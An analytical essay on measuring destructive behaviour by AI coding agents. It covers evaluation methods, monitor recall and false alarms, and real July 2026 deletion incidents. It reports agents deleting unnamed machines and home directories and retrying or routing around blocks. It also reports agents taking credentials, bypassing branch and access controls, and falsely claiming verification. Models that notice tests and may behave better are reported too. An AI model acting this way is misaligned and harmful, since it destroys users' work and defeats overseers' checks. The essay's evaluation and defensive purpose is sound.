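Running every model with and without the cautious instructions allows a direct comparison that the planted-edit scores do not. All three GPT-5.6 models acted destructively without the policy (2.4% of runs for Terra and Luna, 2.9% for Sol), and none did with it. If every model had the same number of runs in this category, the rounded percentages imply at least 170 runs each, and so at least thirteen destructive runs in total. If the policy made no difference, each destructive run would have been equally likely to occur with or without it, and the chance of all thirteen occurring without it would be about 1 in 8,000. This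 calculation assumes the runs are independent, so the evidence is weaker if one badly worded task caused failures in all three models. Even so, the policy very likely helps prevent this kind of mistake.

It did not visibly reduce service disruption, which went from 0.8% to 1.0% for Sol and from 0.0% to 0.3% for Astra. Those changes are small enough to be noise, but the lack of improvement has a plausible explanation. An agent can ask before deleting a customer record because the deletion is explicit, but it may not detect that an enormous search could overload a shared system.

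OpenAI describes the benefit of the policy but not its drawbacks. Alongside the table, it does not report how often the agents paused, how many pauses were necessary or how many tasks the agents finished. It also doesn't say whether anybody in the test answered the agents' questions. An agent that never acted would look perfect in these results, as it would on the avoidance score.

The burden of pauses matters more as models improve, because each pause prevents fewer problems. As an invented example, if the policy causes 30 pauses per 100 tasks, it prevents about 11 misaligned outcomes for Sol (18.8 minus 8.0), so the user answers about three questions for each problem avoided. For Astra, it prevents 0.4, so the user answers about 75 questions for each problem avoided. Many users would stop reading the questions well before that, and approving them unread gives no protection. Real tasks are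 less risky than these, so the number of questions per problem avoided would probably be even higher.

Some people who tried Anthropic's Opus 4.8 before its release complained that it stopped early and paused to ask unnecessary questions. The same group reported that it deleted files when it was debatable whether it needed to. So the model could be too hesitant on one task and too quick to delete files on another. Making it ask more questions on every task would fix only the second problem.

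Codex's Auto-review feature spares the user some approvals by having a second model check certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and block the ones it considers unsafe. After a block, the agent receives an instruction not to try anything substantially similar. OpenAI tested whether its models comply, using office-style tasks that start just after a block. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did.

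Astra complied less often when the obstacle came from the system it was working in, such as an access-denied error. It looked for another way to reach its goal in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI notes that the stakes in these tasks are mostly low. Astra never acted destructively in another set of office tasks, but getting around an obstacle could include deleting whatever is in the way. OpenAI built both tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have learned to pass them specifically.

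### How much a zero proves

Astra's 0.0% does not mean that its true rate of destructive actions is zero, even on these tasks. If a model acts destructively with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing no such action in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* for which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is

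*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 170 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

With 100 runs, a model as destructive as Sol without the policy would have no failures about one time in twenty. With 170 runs, the minimum suggested by the rounding, this would happen less than one time in a hundred, so Astra is very probably better than Sol on these tasks. Zero failures in 170 runs would still be consistent with up to 18 destructive actions in 1,000 similar tasks. OpenAI reports only one decimal place, so 0.0% could include one failure if there were more than 2,000 runs.

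More runs lower the limit only for the kinds of task tested. If OpenAI ran 20 tasks 50 times each, *n* would be 1,000, but the result would be much less informative about a twenty-first task than about those 20. OpenAI similarly cautions in the same card that an absence of failures in the refusal and warning tests does not establish that the model will respect every restriction in other settings.

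### Whether the simulations are realistic enough

The agent may detect that the server is simulated and behave better than it would on a real one. Anthropic's results give this concern some support. Opus 4.7's output included a statement that it was being evaluated in about 9% of runs of the simulated production test, compared with about 1% for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Most of these statements were prompted by inconsistencies in the simulated tool results, which Opus 4.7 was quick to detect. For example, a model that makes up the server's responses one command at a time can easily report a folder as 40 gigabytes and later list files in it that total four.

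For Mythos Preview, though, recognizing the test can explain the low failure rate only under extreme assumptions. If the model were as prone to failure as Opus 4.6 (8.2%) but behaved perfectly whenever it recognized the test, it would have had to recognize the test in about 90% of runs to reach its 0.8% failure rate. It said it recognized the test in only about 1%. It may have recognized the test in other runs without mentioning it, but a real improvement is the simpler explanation.

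The objection is stronger for newer models. According to Anthropic, tests and real use appear to be largely distinguishable in Sonnet 5's internal representations, and Opus 4.8 very consistently rates records of real work as more realistic than records of tests. Anthropic says this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. It also says in the Opus 4.8 card that none of its alignment tests reuse the tools, prompts or detailed scenarios from training, which should keep a model from passing simply because it practised on the same material.

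A better remedy is to give the agent a real computer that it can safely break. In its broader automated audit of Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran some sessions in real sandboxes with a working desktop or Claude Code. *Section 4a* puts Mythos Preview's score for misaligned behaviour in the coding sandboxes at about 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.8 to 2.0 for earlier models. The improvement therefore also appears when no model is inventing the tool results. Sandboxes also seem more convincing, because Opus 4.8 rated real work as more realistic than tests, except for one narrow group of sandbox tests.

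Tests on a real computer also catch errors that a simulation may miss. A real shell runs a command exactly as the agent typed it, even if a variable in the path holds the wrong value. A model simulating the shell has to predict what the command would delete, and it may make the same error as the agent and produce output showing that the command worked as intended. A simulation could therefore miss a loss like the home directories that GPT-5.6 reportedly erased.

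OpenAI calls its workplace applications realistic but does not explain how they work internally, so it is hard to judge whether they have the same weakness. It treats its alignment tests as one of several sources of evidence, along with replays of its employees' real coding sessions.

An artificial setting can make a model look more destructive than it is, as well as less. An agent that believes the server is fake may delete backups it would leave alone on a real one, because it thinks no one can be hurt. The pressure in these tests also raises the measured rate, since few real tasks combine a deadline, an absent user and a tempting shortcut. Because errors are possible in both directions, the percentages are poor estimates of what happens in real use. They are more useful for comparing models on the same test, provided that the models are about equally likely to notice that they are being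 tested. That condition did not hold for Opus 4.7 and its predecessors.

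## Replays of real coding sessions with a new model

A replay test takes its situations from recordings of real work and changes only the model, whereas planted edits and simulated offices are situations that testers made up. OpenAI replayed its employees' Codex sessions to compare coding models before releasing GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

### How a replay works

For example, an engineer might have worked on the online shop last month with an older model. After the agent added a discount to `prices.py`, the engineer typed "the disk is nearly full, free up some space and rerun the report". The older model cleared some temporary files and reported back.

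To replay this session, the tester cuts it right after the engineer's message and discards everything the older model did next. The new model receives the conversation up to the cut and continues as if the older model's turns were its own. The replay ends when the new model returns control to the user, which may be after dozens of commands. A monitor, a separate model with written criteria, then reviews what the new model did and labels any misbehaviour.

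Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI describe the full procedure in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They choose the cut points at random from recent traffic, so ordinary requests are as common in the sample as in real use. They search the replays for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour, add any they find, and then freeze the criteria. The share of replays that show a given kind of misbehaviour is their forecast of how often the new model will show it in real use. After release, they apply the same criteria to real traffic and measure the forecast's error.

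For a chatbot, this requires little more than text. A coding agent also needs somewhere to run its commands, and the obvious place won't do. An unreleased model on the engineer's real server could cause exactly the damage that the test should predict, and the server has changed since last month anyway. So OpenAI has another model simulate the responses of the tools, with several aids:

- a copy of the project's files as they were at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator can run commands
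- the recording of the original session
- a database of commands and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to some network services.

If the new model runs a command that the older model also ran, the simulator can return the recorded response. This also reproduces failures such as dropped connections, which matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

The container lets the simulator run commands on real files instead of predicting the results, which avoids part of the weakness of fully simulated servers. The simulator still has to make up what happens on other machines and in cloud storage, where some of the worst losses can occur. OpenAI also replays only sessions whose files it can reconstruct, which may exclude some of the messier ones.

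In Anthropic's replays of Claude Code sessions, the judge checks only whether the next action is destructive, so the result is closer to a deletion rate than any result from OpenAI's replays. But if the judge evaluates only that one action, an agent that explores first and deletes the backups ten commands later would pass the test.

### What the severity levels measure

OpenAI's monitor assigns each replay a category of misbehaviour and a severity from 0 to 4. Most of the misbehaviour it finds is mild, such as an agent overstating its confidence or success. The cards focus on severity 3, which OpenAI defines as misaligned behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to".

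OpenAI gives four examples of severity 3: deleting data from cloud storage without the user's approval, disabling monitoring systems, using obfuscation to get around security controls, and uploading potentially sensitive data to unapproved services. Only the first is a destructive action, so the severity 3 rate includes more than deletions.

The four cases that OpenAI published from Astra's replays also involve actions that a user could strongly object to even though no data was deleted. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. It edited a deployment script to get past a rule that allowed only the main branch into production. It bypassed an application's access controls to add test users directly to the database, and it gave an hourly automated helper much broader permissions than the job needed.

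The rate can also leave out real losses. If an agent overwrites one line of `README.md`, the monitor may well assign it severity 1 or 2. Severity 4 requires the behaviour to be part of a broader misaligned plan, so an agent that wiped a company's database by accident would presumably get a 3. OpenAI has never observed a genuine severity 4 case in real use.

Accidents may also be hard to detect, because OpenAI determines misalignment by judging the agent's chain of thought. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in the blog post *GPT-5.6*, objects that this comes close to requiring a guilty mind. An agent that means to delete a temporary folder but gets the path wrong has nothing incriminating in its reasoning. OpenAI does count careless destruction as misaligned, so the monitor might still flag this case, but it probably detects deliberate shortcuts more easily than mistakes.

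The monitor also checks the agent's reports to the user for deception, which the planted-edit test doesn't measure. But a severity 3 count doesn't distinguish an agent that deleted the backups and said so from one that deleted them and didn't mention it. The replay also ends when the agent returns control to the user, so it can't show whether the agent would have admitted the loss if asked.

### Results for three models

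| Card | Models compared | Severity 3 result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.01% for both |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 | more often for Sol; rates only in a chart |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.063% for Astra, 0.135% for Sol |

*GPT-5.5.* In April, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 Thinking in several categories, with nearly all of the difference at low severity. The two models had the same rate at severity 3, but this is weak evidence that they were equally safe, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of replays and comparing such rare events takes a great many. If one model's true rate were 0.01% and the other's 0.02%, it would take about 115,000 replays of each to expect a statistically significant difference.

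The low-severity results are more interesting. To explain the totals, OpenAI grouped the flagged replays by the user's situation and the model's harmful action. In some of the groups with significant increases, GPT-5.5 acted as though existing work was its own. In others, it ignored the user's limits on which code it could change, or made changes when the user had only asked a question.

An agent that mistakes the user's lines in `test_prices.py` for its own will remove them when told to "undo everything you did". The card doesn't report how often this confusion led to a loss, and in some cases the model may only have taken credit for the user's code. Still, the replays showed that the model with the best avoidance score had a habit that could threaten a user's edits.

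*GPT-5.6 Sol.* In the July card, OpenAI reports that Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and that monitoring of real internal use found increases of similar size. OpenAI suspects this is partly because Sol is more persistent at the highest reasoning efforts, the settings at which the model thinks longest. OpenAI employees use these settings widely. System prompts that urge the model to keep going can strengthen the effect.

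In the shop, persistence would matter once the temporary files were gone and the disk was still nearly full. A less persistent model might stop there and say so, while a more persistent one would look for something else to delete and might choose the folder of old backups because it is large. Persistence makes an agent useful on hard tasks, but it also gives the agent more chances to do something the user never wanted.

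OpenAI published three cases from its monitoring of Sol's real internal use. In the only destructive one, Sol cleaned up virtual machines the user had not named. In another, it wrote in a research draft that it had verified an equation when it had not. In the third, it used login credentials without authorization.

OpenAI calls the absolute rates low, but Mowshowitz disagrees. He reads the chart as showing severity 3 circumvention of restrictions in about 0.25% of tasks. That figure is hard to reconcile with the Astra card, where Sol's rate for all categories together is 0.135%. The two cards used different sessions and somewhat different criteria, which may explain the gap, but Mowshowitz may also have misread the chart because its numbers are so small. His wider argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. OpenAI advises users to supervise Sol's work, particularly in long sessions, but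 Mowshowitz observes that fewer and fewer of them do.

*GPT-6 Astra.* The September card is the first of the three to give counts. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks with both Sol and Astra, and the monitor flagged 73 of Sol's replays and 34 of Astra's at severity 3, a reduction of 53%. If the models were equally prone to this behaviour, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 4,000 tries. The size of the reduction is less certain, with a 95% range of about 30% to 69% if the flags are treated as independent.

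Milder flags also became less common, falling from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra. OpenAI lists deception, concealed uncertainty, exfiltration (sending data where it should not go) and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) among the categories that decreased, but does not list destructive actions. Flags for searching for credentials increased. The replays are good evidence that Astra is better behaved than Sol overall, but they don't show how much less often it deletes things.

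Misbehaviour rates can be safely compared only within each of the three cards. The reported rate of severe misbehaviour was 0.01% for GPT-5.5 and 0.135% for Sol, but OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that its severity levels are not directly comparable with earlier ones. For Astra, OpenAI widened the monitor's list from 6 categories of misalignment to 11 and used only tasks in which the recorded agent had called at least one tool. These changes would produce more flags even if the models were identical.

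### How realistic the replays are

To check the tool simulator, OpenAI shows a judging model the original continuation of a session and the replayed one, and asks which is real. If the judging model can't tell them apart, it should pick the replay half the time.

With GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge, the replay was picked over the original 47.5% of the time for GPT-5.5. With Sol as the judge, the replay was picked 42% of the time for Sol and 42.6% for Astra. The lower rates do not necessarily mean that the simulator got worse, since Sol is newer than GPT-5.4 Thinking and may be better at spotting a replay.

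A simple model makes these numbers easier to interpret. If the judge recognizes the original in a share *d* of cases and guesses in the rest, the replay's win rate is

*q* = (1 − *d*)/2, so *d* = 1 − 2*q*

| Replays | Replay wins (*q*) | Cases the judge could tell apart (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 15% |

In a related experiment on about 120,000 internal Codex sessions, Williams and colleagues found that the replay won 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all of them. By the same calculation, the judge could tell the two apart in 77% of cases without the aids and in 1% with them. But the researchers had tuned the simulator's prompt to fool this kind of judge, and the judge's prompt to resist it, so a person or a different model might be better at telling them apart.

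A simulator could also convince the judge without being accurate, for example by returning a plausible reply from a cloud server when the real server would have refused the command. The judge can underrate an accurate simulator too, because the continuations come from different models and it may recognize a difference in style that has nothing to do with the tools.

Even an imperfect simulator can support a fair comparison. This is why OpenAI replays both the old model and the new one instead of comparing the new model's replays with the old model's real use. If the simulation multiplies every model's rate by the same factor *b*, the factor cancels:

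(*b* × rate of Astra)/(*b* × rate of Sol) = rate of Astra/rate of Sol

The factor may differ between the two models. The simulator is less reliable when the new model acts differently from the recorded one, because the simulator then has to invent more responses instead of reusing the recorded ones.

OpenAI's experience with chat suggests that the direction of a forecast is more reliable than its size. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts for earlier GPT-5 models with what happened after release. Among kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, the largest error was in predicting how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000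 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one. The real environment is harder to reproduce for a coding agent than for a chatbot, so an error of this size in a severity 3 rate would not be surprising. The best check so far on coding work is OpenAI's with Sol, where real internal use moved in the direction the replays had predicted.

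A replay also covers only one turn of a session that another model began. If Sol gradually loses track of which files belong to the user over three hours, a replay that starts in the last twenty minutes will understate the problem. A replay can also count a mistake against the new model that the earlier model made and the new one would have avoided. The sessions come from OpenAI's own engineers, and the company warns that the results reflect risk inside OpenAI more than risk to its customers.

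### How much the monitor misses

A severity 3 rate depends on the monitor as well as the agent. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI measured the monitor's recall, the share of real cases it catches, on 21 internal sessions that staff had labelled severity 3. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each session, and it flagged severity 3 or above in 97.6% of runs (205 of 210). On 63 sessions that staff considered borderline, recall was 69%.

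The first figure is high but covers only 21 sessions, and rereading a session ten times doesn't add new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it found the 21 sessions. Its reviewers mainly read sessions that the monitor has already rated 3 or 4. If the 21 came from those, high recall was almost guaranteed, and we can learn little from it about cases the monitor had never caught.

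In a more demanding test, OpenAI removed a category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and checked how the monitor rated sessions of that kind. It still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at 2 or above, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. More than half of the severe cases of a new kind of misbehaviour could therefore fall outside the sessions that people mainly review. OpenAI was developing further stages to pick out unusual cases at lower severities.

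False alarms also matter because real cases are so rare. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 1 in 5,000 harmless replays, it would produce about 11 false flags in 54,218 tasks, nearly a third of Astra's 34 flags. Sol would have about as many false flags. Removing them from both totals would leave roughly 23 flags for Astra and 62 for Sol, making Astra's improvement look proportionally larger.

An error that affected only one model could have exaggerated the improvement. Astra's chain of thought is less informative to monitors than Sol's, so the monitor may miss more of what Astra does. For this to explain the whole difference, the monitor would have to catch Astra's severe actions less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for deletions, because OpenAI's tests indicate that highly destructive actions are usually recognizable from the commands alone. It is more plausible for subtly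 misleading reports.

### From a small rate to a number of incidents

A rate of 0.063% sounds negligible, and for one task it nearly is. To find the expected number of incidents, multiply the rate *p* by the number of tasks *N*:

| Severity 3 rate | 1,000 tasks | 100,000 tasks | 1 million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (GPT-5.5, April card) | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.063% (Astra) | 0.6 | 63 | 630 |
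| 0.135% (Sol, September card) | 1.4 | 135 | 1,350 |

The chance of at least one incident in *N* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *p* is the chance of an incident in a single task. A task is one request and everything the agent does before it returns control to the user, so a working session usually contains several. If every request is equally risky, the formula gives a 0.6% chance for Astra and 1.3% for Sol over a session of ten requests.

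An engineer who makes 20 requests a day for 230 working days makes 4,600 a year. At the September rates, they should expect about three severity 3 incidents a year with Astra and six with Sol. Ordinary customers may see fewer because they may have less privileged access and use lower reasoning efforts. They may also see more because they may know less about what to forbid. A company with a hundred such engineers should still expect hundreds of incidents a year, even with Astra.

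Only some of these flags would involve lost data. If, hypothetically, one flag in four were for a destructive action, the 54,218 tasks would have produced about 8 deletions with Astra and 18 with Sol. A difference that small could be due to chance, even though the difference in all severity 3 flags is not. To show that a new model deletes less in ordinary work, OpenAI would have to publish the destructive flags separately and probably run more replays. Planted edits avoid this problem by provoking failures in more than one run in ten, but they create an unnatural situation.

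### Why Sol tied with GPT-5.5 on one test and did worse on the other

Sol matched GPT-5.5's combined score of 0.44 on the planted-edit test. This doesn't contradict the replays, in which Sol took severity 3 actions more often.

The simplest reason is that the replays and the combined score count different things. Copying a login token to another machine is a severity 3 action, but it doesn't change a user's edits, so it doesn't affect the combined score. Sol could protect files as well as GPT-5.5 and still do worse in the replays.

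It probably did not protect files quite as well, though, since its avoidance score was lower (0.83 against 0.88). The combined score can hide this because it rewards finishing the task. Here is one set of numbers that fits both models' published scores, per 100 runs:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the task | 50 | 55 |
| Finished, but overwrote the user's work | 6 | 11 |
| Finished with the user's work intact | 44 | 44 |
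| Overwrote the user's work without finishing | 6 | 6 |

In this invented breakdown, Sol finishes five more tasks but overwrites the user's work in all five, so the combined score does not change. Extra persistence could easily have this effect. The replay monitor gives no credit for finishing tasks, so the same change in behaviour would produce more flags there.

Training may have widened the gap. Training to spare a user's edits evidently carried over poorly even to the reversion test, so it probably wouldn't stop a model from borrowing credentials or deleting the wrong virtual machine. The replays also include many sessions at the highest reasoning efforts, where OpenAI thinks Sol's persistence causes the most trouble, while the card doesn't give the effort used for the planted-edit scores.

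Someone choosing between the two models in July could better judge how often an agent would overstep in everyday work from the replays, and what it would do when it found a half-finished edit from the avoidance score. The combined score alone would have suggested that the models were about equal.

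## What happened when the agents were used

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, published on July 9, 2026, includes one case in which Sol destroyed data while OpenAI's own staff were using it. Within about a week, several outside developers reported that the same model had destroyed their files or a database. These losses had different causes, so a test that could catch one of them would often miss another.

### Virtual machines the user had not named

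An OpenAI employee told Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software), which are called machines 1, 2 and 3 in the monitor's summary of the session that OpenAI published. Sol looked for them in one namespace (a named group of machines) and did not find them. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, killed the processes running there and force-removed worktrees.

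A worktree is an extra working directory attached to a Git project that lets a programmer have two branches open at once. Git normally won't remove a worktree that contains uncommitted changes unless the removal is forced. Sol later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 may have been lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

This is a case of the agent deleting more than the user asked it to, one of the four causes of loss. It resembles a mistaken target, but Sol had the right names and could see that these machines didn't match them. It may have guessed that they were the same machines under new names, but it could have checked by asking the user. OpenAI's general explanation for misbehaviour in coding is that its models tend to assume an action is allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. That fits this case well, because the user had authorized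 the deletion of three particular machines and had never said to leave the others alone.

OpenAI presents the case as an illustration and doesn't say how many similar ones its monitor found. Anthropic gives even less detail in the summary of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, acknowledging destructive actions without saying how many there were or giving a number of sessions. The two products share an underlying model, so the warning applies to both Fable 5, which anyone can use, and the restricted Mythos 5.

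### The July 2026 deletions

Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, reported that Sol had wiped nearly every file on a Mac during a cleanup task. According to Slashdot, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported losing an entire production database a few days later. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) says Sol had decided on its own to run "destructive integration tests". It also mentions a third developer, Joey Kudish, who said Sol had deleted files it should not have touched.

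On July 16, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, posted an explanation that Willison (2026) reproduces. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions were most common when the user had turned on full-access mode and was running Codex without the sandbox or Auto-review. In those cases, the model tried to override the `HOME` variable to define a temporary directory, made what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake", and deleted the real home directory.

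`HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that programs inherit from the shell that starts them. Many programs use it to find the folder where they keep the user's settings. A programmer who wants to run tests without disturbing those settings can point `HOME` at an empty temporary folder and delete that folder afterwards. This is a sensible precaution, and Sol may have been attempting something like it. Sottiaux's statement doesn't include the actual commands, but two lines are enough to produce the mistake:

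```
tmp=$(mktemp -d)
HOME="$tmp" pytest; rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line creates a temporary folder and stores its path in `tmp`. The second runs the project's tests with `HOME` set to that folder, but the new value applies only to `pytest`. `HOME` still has its usual value when the shell runs `rm`, so the command deletes the files in the user's home directory. This can also happen if the agent changes `HOME` in one shell and runs the cleanup in another.

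Ending the second line with `rm -rf "$tmp"` would have been safe. Even if `tmp` had lost its value, the command would have deleted nothing. `HOME` almost always has a value, and passing it to `rm -rf` deletes the user's home directory.

Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* attributes the wiped Mac to this, which is plausible, but this doesn't explain the lost database. Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, often with a real database, and many of them empty the tables before each run, which is harmless on a test database. Sol may have identified the database as the production one and run the tests anyway, which would be a breach of scope, or it may have taken it for a test copy, which would be a mistaken target. The published accounts don't establish which happened.

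Vaughan writes that every reported deletion happened in full-access mode without a sandbox. This is expected, since the default sandbox should protect both the home directory and a database on another machine.

### The fixes

Sottiaux's July statement promised changes to the instructions Codex gives the model, more guidance towards safer permission settings, additional safeguards and a post-mortem within days. News of the completed fixes followed in August. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists three:

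- an instruction to Codex not to reuse system environment variables such as `HOME`
- stronger automatic checks on high-risk deletion commands
- additional reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour.

The instruction addresses the July mistake most directly. An agent that always uses a new name for its temporary folder can't confuse that folder with the home directory in this way. But the model can still stop following an instruction in a long session.

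An automatic check doesn't depend on the model's memory, but it has to determine what a command will delete. `rm -rf "$HOME"` is easy to recognize, but `python cleanup.py` is much harder to check because the deletion is inside a script that the agent wrote a few minutes earlier. A sandbox handles both cases the same way because the operating system blocks the deletion itself, however the agent attempts it.

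Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a consultancy's briefing based on reporting by The Decoder, gives a somewhat different account. It reports that Codex now verifies the target of every deletion command, and that OpenAI removed a way for full-access mode to be turned on unintentionally. If this is right, some users may have run Codex without a sandbox when they hadn't chosen to, which would weaken the argument that they had accepted the risk.

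Neither account includes the commands that caused the losses or the number of people affected. A full post-mortem could provide both and show whether the database loss had the same cause.

The August fixes can't be expected to prevent every kind of damage. A later bug report by a user called lasertiger, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, describes damage by GPT-6 Sol, a newer model, that the user says cost more than $10,000. Systemd starts and manages services on most Linux servers. The report is unconfirmed, but if it is accurate, an agent with permission to restart a machine did far more than that, and a rule about reusing `HOME` would not have prevented it.

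### Similar losses with Claude Code

In December 2025, seven months before the Codex reports, Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. Willison (2025) quotes the command that Claude later found in the log:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The command deletes each item on the list in turn. The first three are project folders, and `~/` is the shell's abbreviation for the user's home directory. The result was the same as in July, although no variable was involved.

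*Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a blog post from Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, describes the same loss happening in a different way in November 2025. Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named `~`. When it later tried to remove the folder with `rm -rf ~`, the shell replaced `~` with the path of the home directory before `rm` ran.

In another case from that month, the user had left Claude Code's approval prompts on. According to Docker, the permission system failed to detect that a command would expand into something destructive, and the user approved the command. An approval prompt is much less useful if it shows the command as typed instead of the files that will be deleted.

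Later losses involved scripts. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable for a script to clean up temporary files left by other agents. One test checked that the script would refuse to delete the home directory, and the script did refuse. But the test used the same variable name for that directory's path and for its own temporary files, so its cleanup step deleted the home directory. Guillemot lost 700 GB, though most of it was recoverable from Git, session logs and other records.

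By then, Anthropic's safety system had judged the work risky and switched the session from Fable to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8, which ran the test. Tom's Hardware speculates that Fable might have caught the error. The switch makes system cards harder to apply, because a destructive-action rate measured on one model doesn't describe a session that uses three models.

In the largest loss by number of files, a developer had told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the original files alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that one of the copies contained 614 junctions (Windows folders that point to another location), which led back to the originals. The agent's cleanup script followed them and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 live working files.

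The script had a safeguard for linked folders, but according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, it protected only the junctions themselves, not the folders nested below them. The deletion also reached the `.git` folder, so the developer lost the committed versions along with the current ones. Both articles rely on a Reddit post that is no longer online.

### Which test would have caught each case

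eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* sets the July reports beside the virtual-machine case and Sol's lower avoidance score, as though the card had predicted them. The card did show that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to exceed a user's request. It is much less clear that it predicted deletions in which the model got a path wrong.

| Case | Cause of the loss | Test most likely to catch it |
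|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines, GPT-5.6 Sol | Deleted more than the user asked | Simulated workplace, or a replay |
| Wiped Mac, GPT-5.6 Sol | Mistaken target | A real computer with decoy files outside the project |
| Production database, GPT-5.6 Sol | Unclear: too broad, mistaken target or both | Simulated production system |
| `~/` in a list, Claude Code | Mistaken target | A real computer with decoy files |
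| Test cleanup, Opus 4.8 | Mistaken target | The same |
| Junctions, Claude Code | Mistaken target | The same, with linked folders among the files |

Anthropic's simulated production test closely matches the virtual machine case because it also tempts the agent with a harmful way around an obstacle. OpenAI's office tasks also include items that are easy to confuse, but in business applications rather than on servers. OpenAI's monitor flagged the real session, so a replay of a similar one would probably have produced a flag too. The planted-edit test would probably have missed the problem, even though the user may have lost uncommitted work, because the user had asked for a deletion and the question was which machines the request covered.

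A simulated production system could include a production database and a test copy with a similar name. If the agent ran destructive tests on the production database, the grader could read its reasoning to see whether it had confused the two or had known the difference and continued. Lemos's report alone isn't enough to make that distinction.

The mistaken paths are the hardest cases for the published tests to catch. The agent wasn't restoring a file to an earlier version, so there was no conflict with a user's edit. It also didn't intend to exceed the request, which makes the mistake hard for a replay monitor to detect. In the planted-edit test, the changes are in the agent's task environment, and OpenAI does not say whether the grader checks the home directory. If the test runs in a disposable container, that directory may be nearly empty, and the agent may face no penalty for deleting it.

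Replays have the further problem of rarity. Suppose a model deletes the home directory in one task out of 100,000. The chance that a set of 54,218 replays, the number OpenAI used for Astra, contains no such deletion is

(1 − 0.00001)⁵⁴²¹⁸ ≈ 0.58

so the replays would more likely than not miss the problem entirely. It would take about 300,000 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, assuming that the monitor recognizes it and that the replayed sessions give the agent the same access.

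A more direct test would be fairly simple to build. The tester could fill the home directory of a real but disposable computer with decoy files, record a checksum (a short code that changes if the contents change) for each one, and give the agent tasks that involve creating and cleaning up temporary folders. Some tasks could include the traps from these cases, such as a folder named `~`, a test that needs a different `HOME`, or a junction that points out of the project. Afterwards, a program would compare the checksums. The result wouldn't depend on the agent's intentions, so a mistake in a path would count the same as a reckless decision.

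If 30,000 runs produced no losses, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on the loss rate at about one in 10,000 for tasks of this kind. At that rate, a large number of users could still see occasional disasters. But the traps would raise the failure rate, so a much smaller number of runs might be enough to find a model's weaknesses and compare it with its predecessor.

None of the six cases in the table is a clear example of an agent overwriting a user's edits, the cause that OpenAI's planted-edit test covers best. But these overwrites may well be both the most common kind of loss and the least reported. OpenAI saw enough of them during training to build a test for them. Someone who loses ten lines of `prices.py` usually retypes them and may not even know that the agent was responsible, while someone who loses everything on a computer posts about it online.

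### How rare the deletions are

A single well-documented case can show that a failure is possible, and often how it happens. In the December log, an agent put the home directory in a list of folders to delete, so this failure is possible however many test runs are clean. Cases can also show that a safeguard doesn't work as expected, as when the approval prompt didn't show what the command would delete.

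Incident reports can't show how often a failure occurs. OpenAI told users that the July deletions happened extremely rarely and, as The Decoder reported, that they should not happen at all, even without the sandbox, but it did not publish a rate with that statement. The handful of reports it investigated is at best the numerator of that rate. The denominator would be the number of tasks people ran in full-access mode or, more precisely, the number in which the model tried to change `HOME`.

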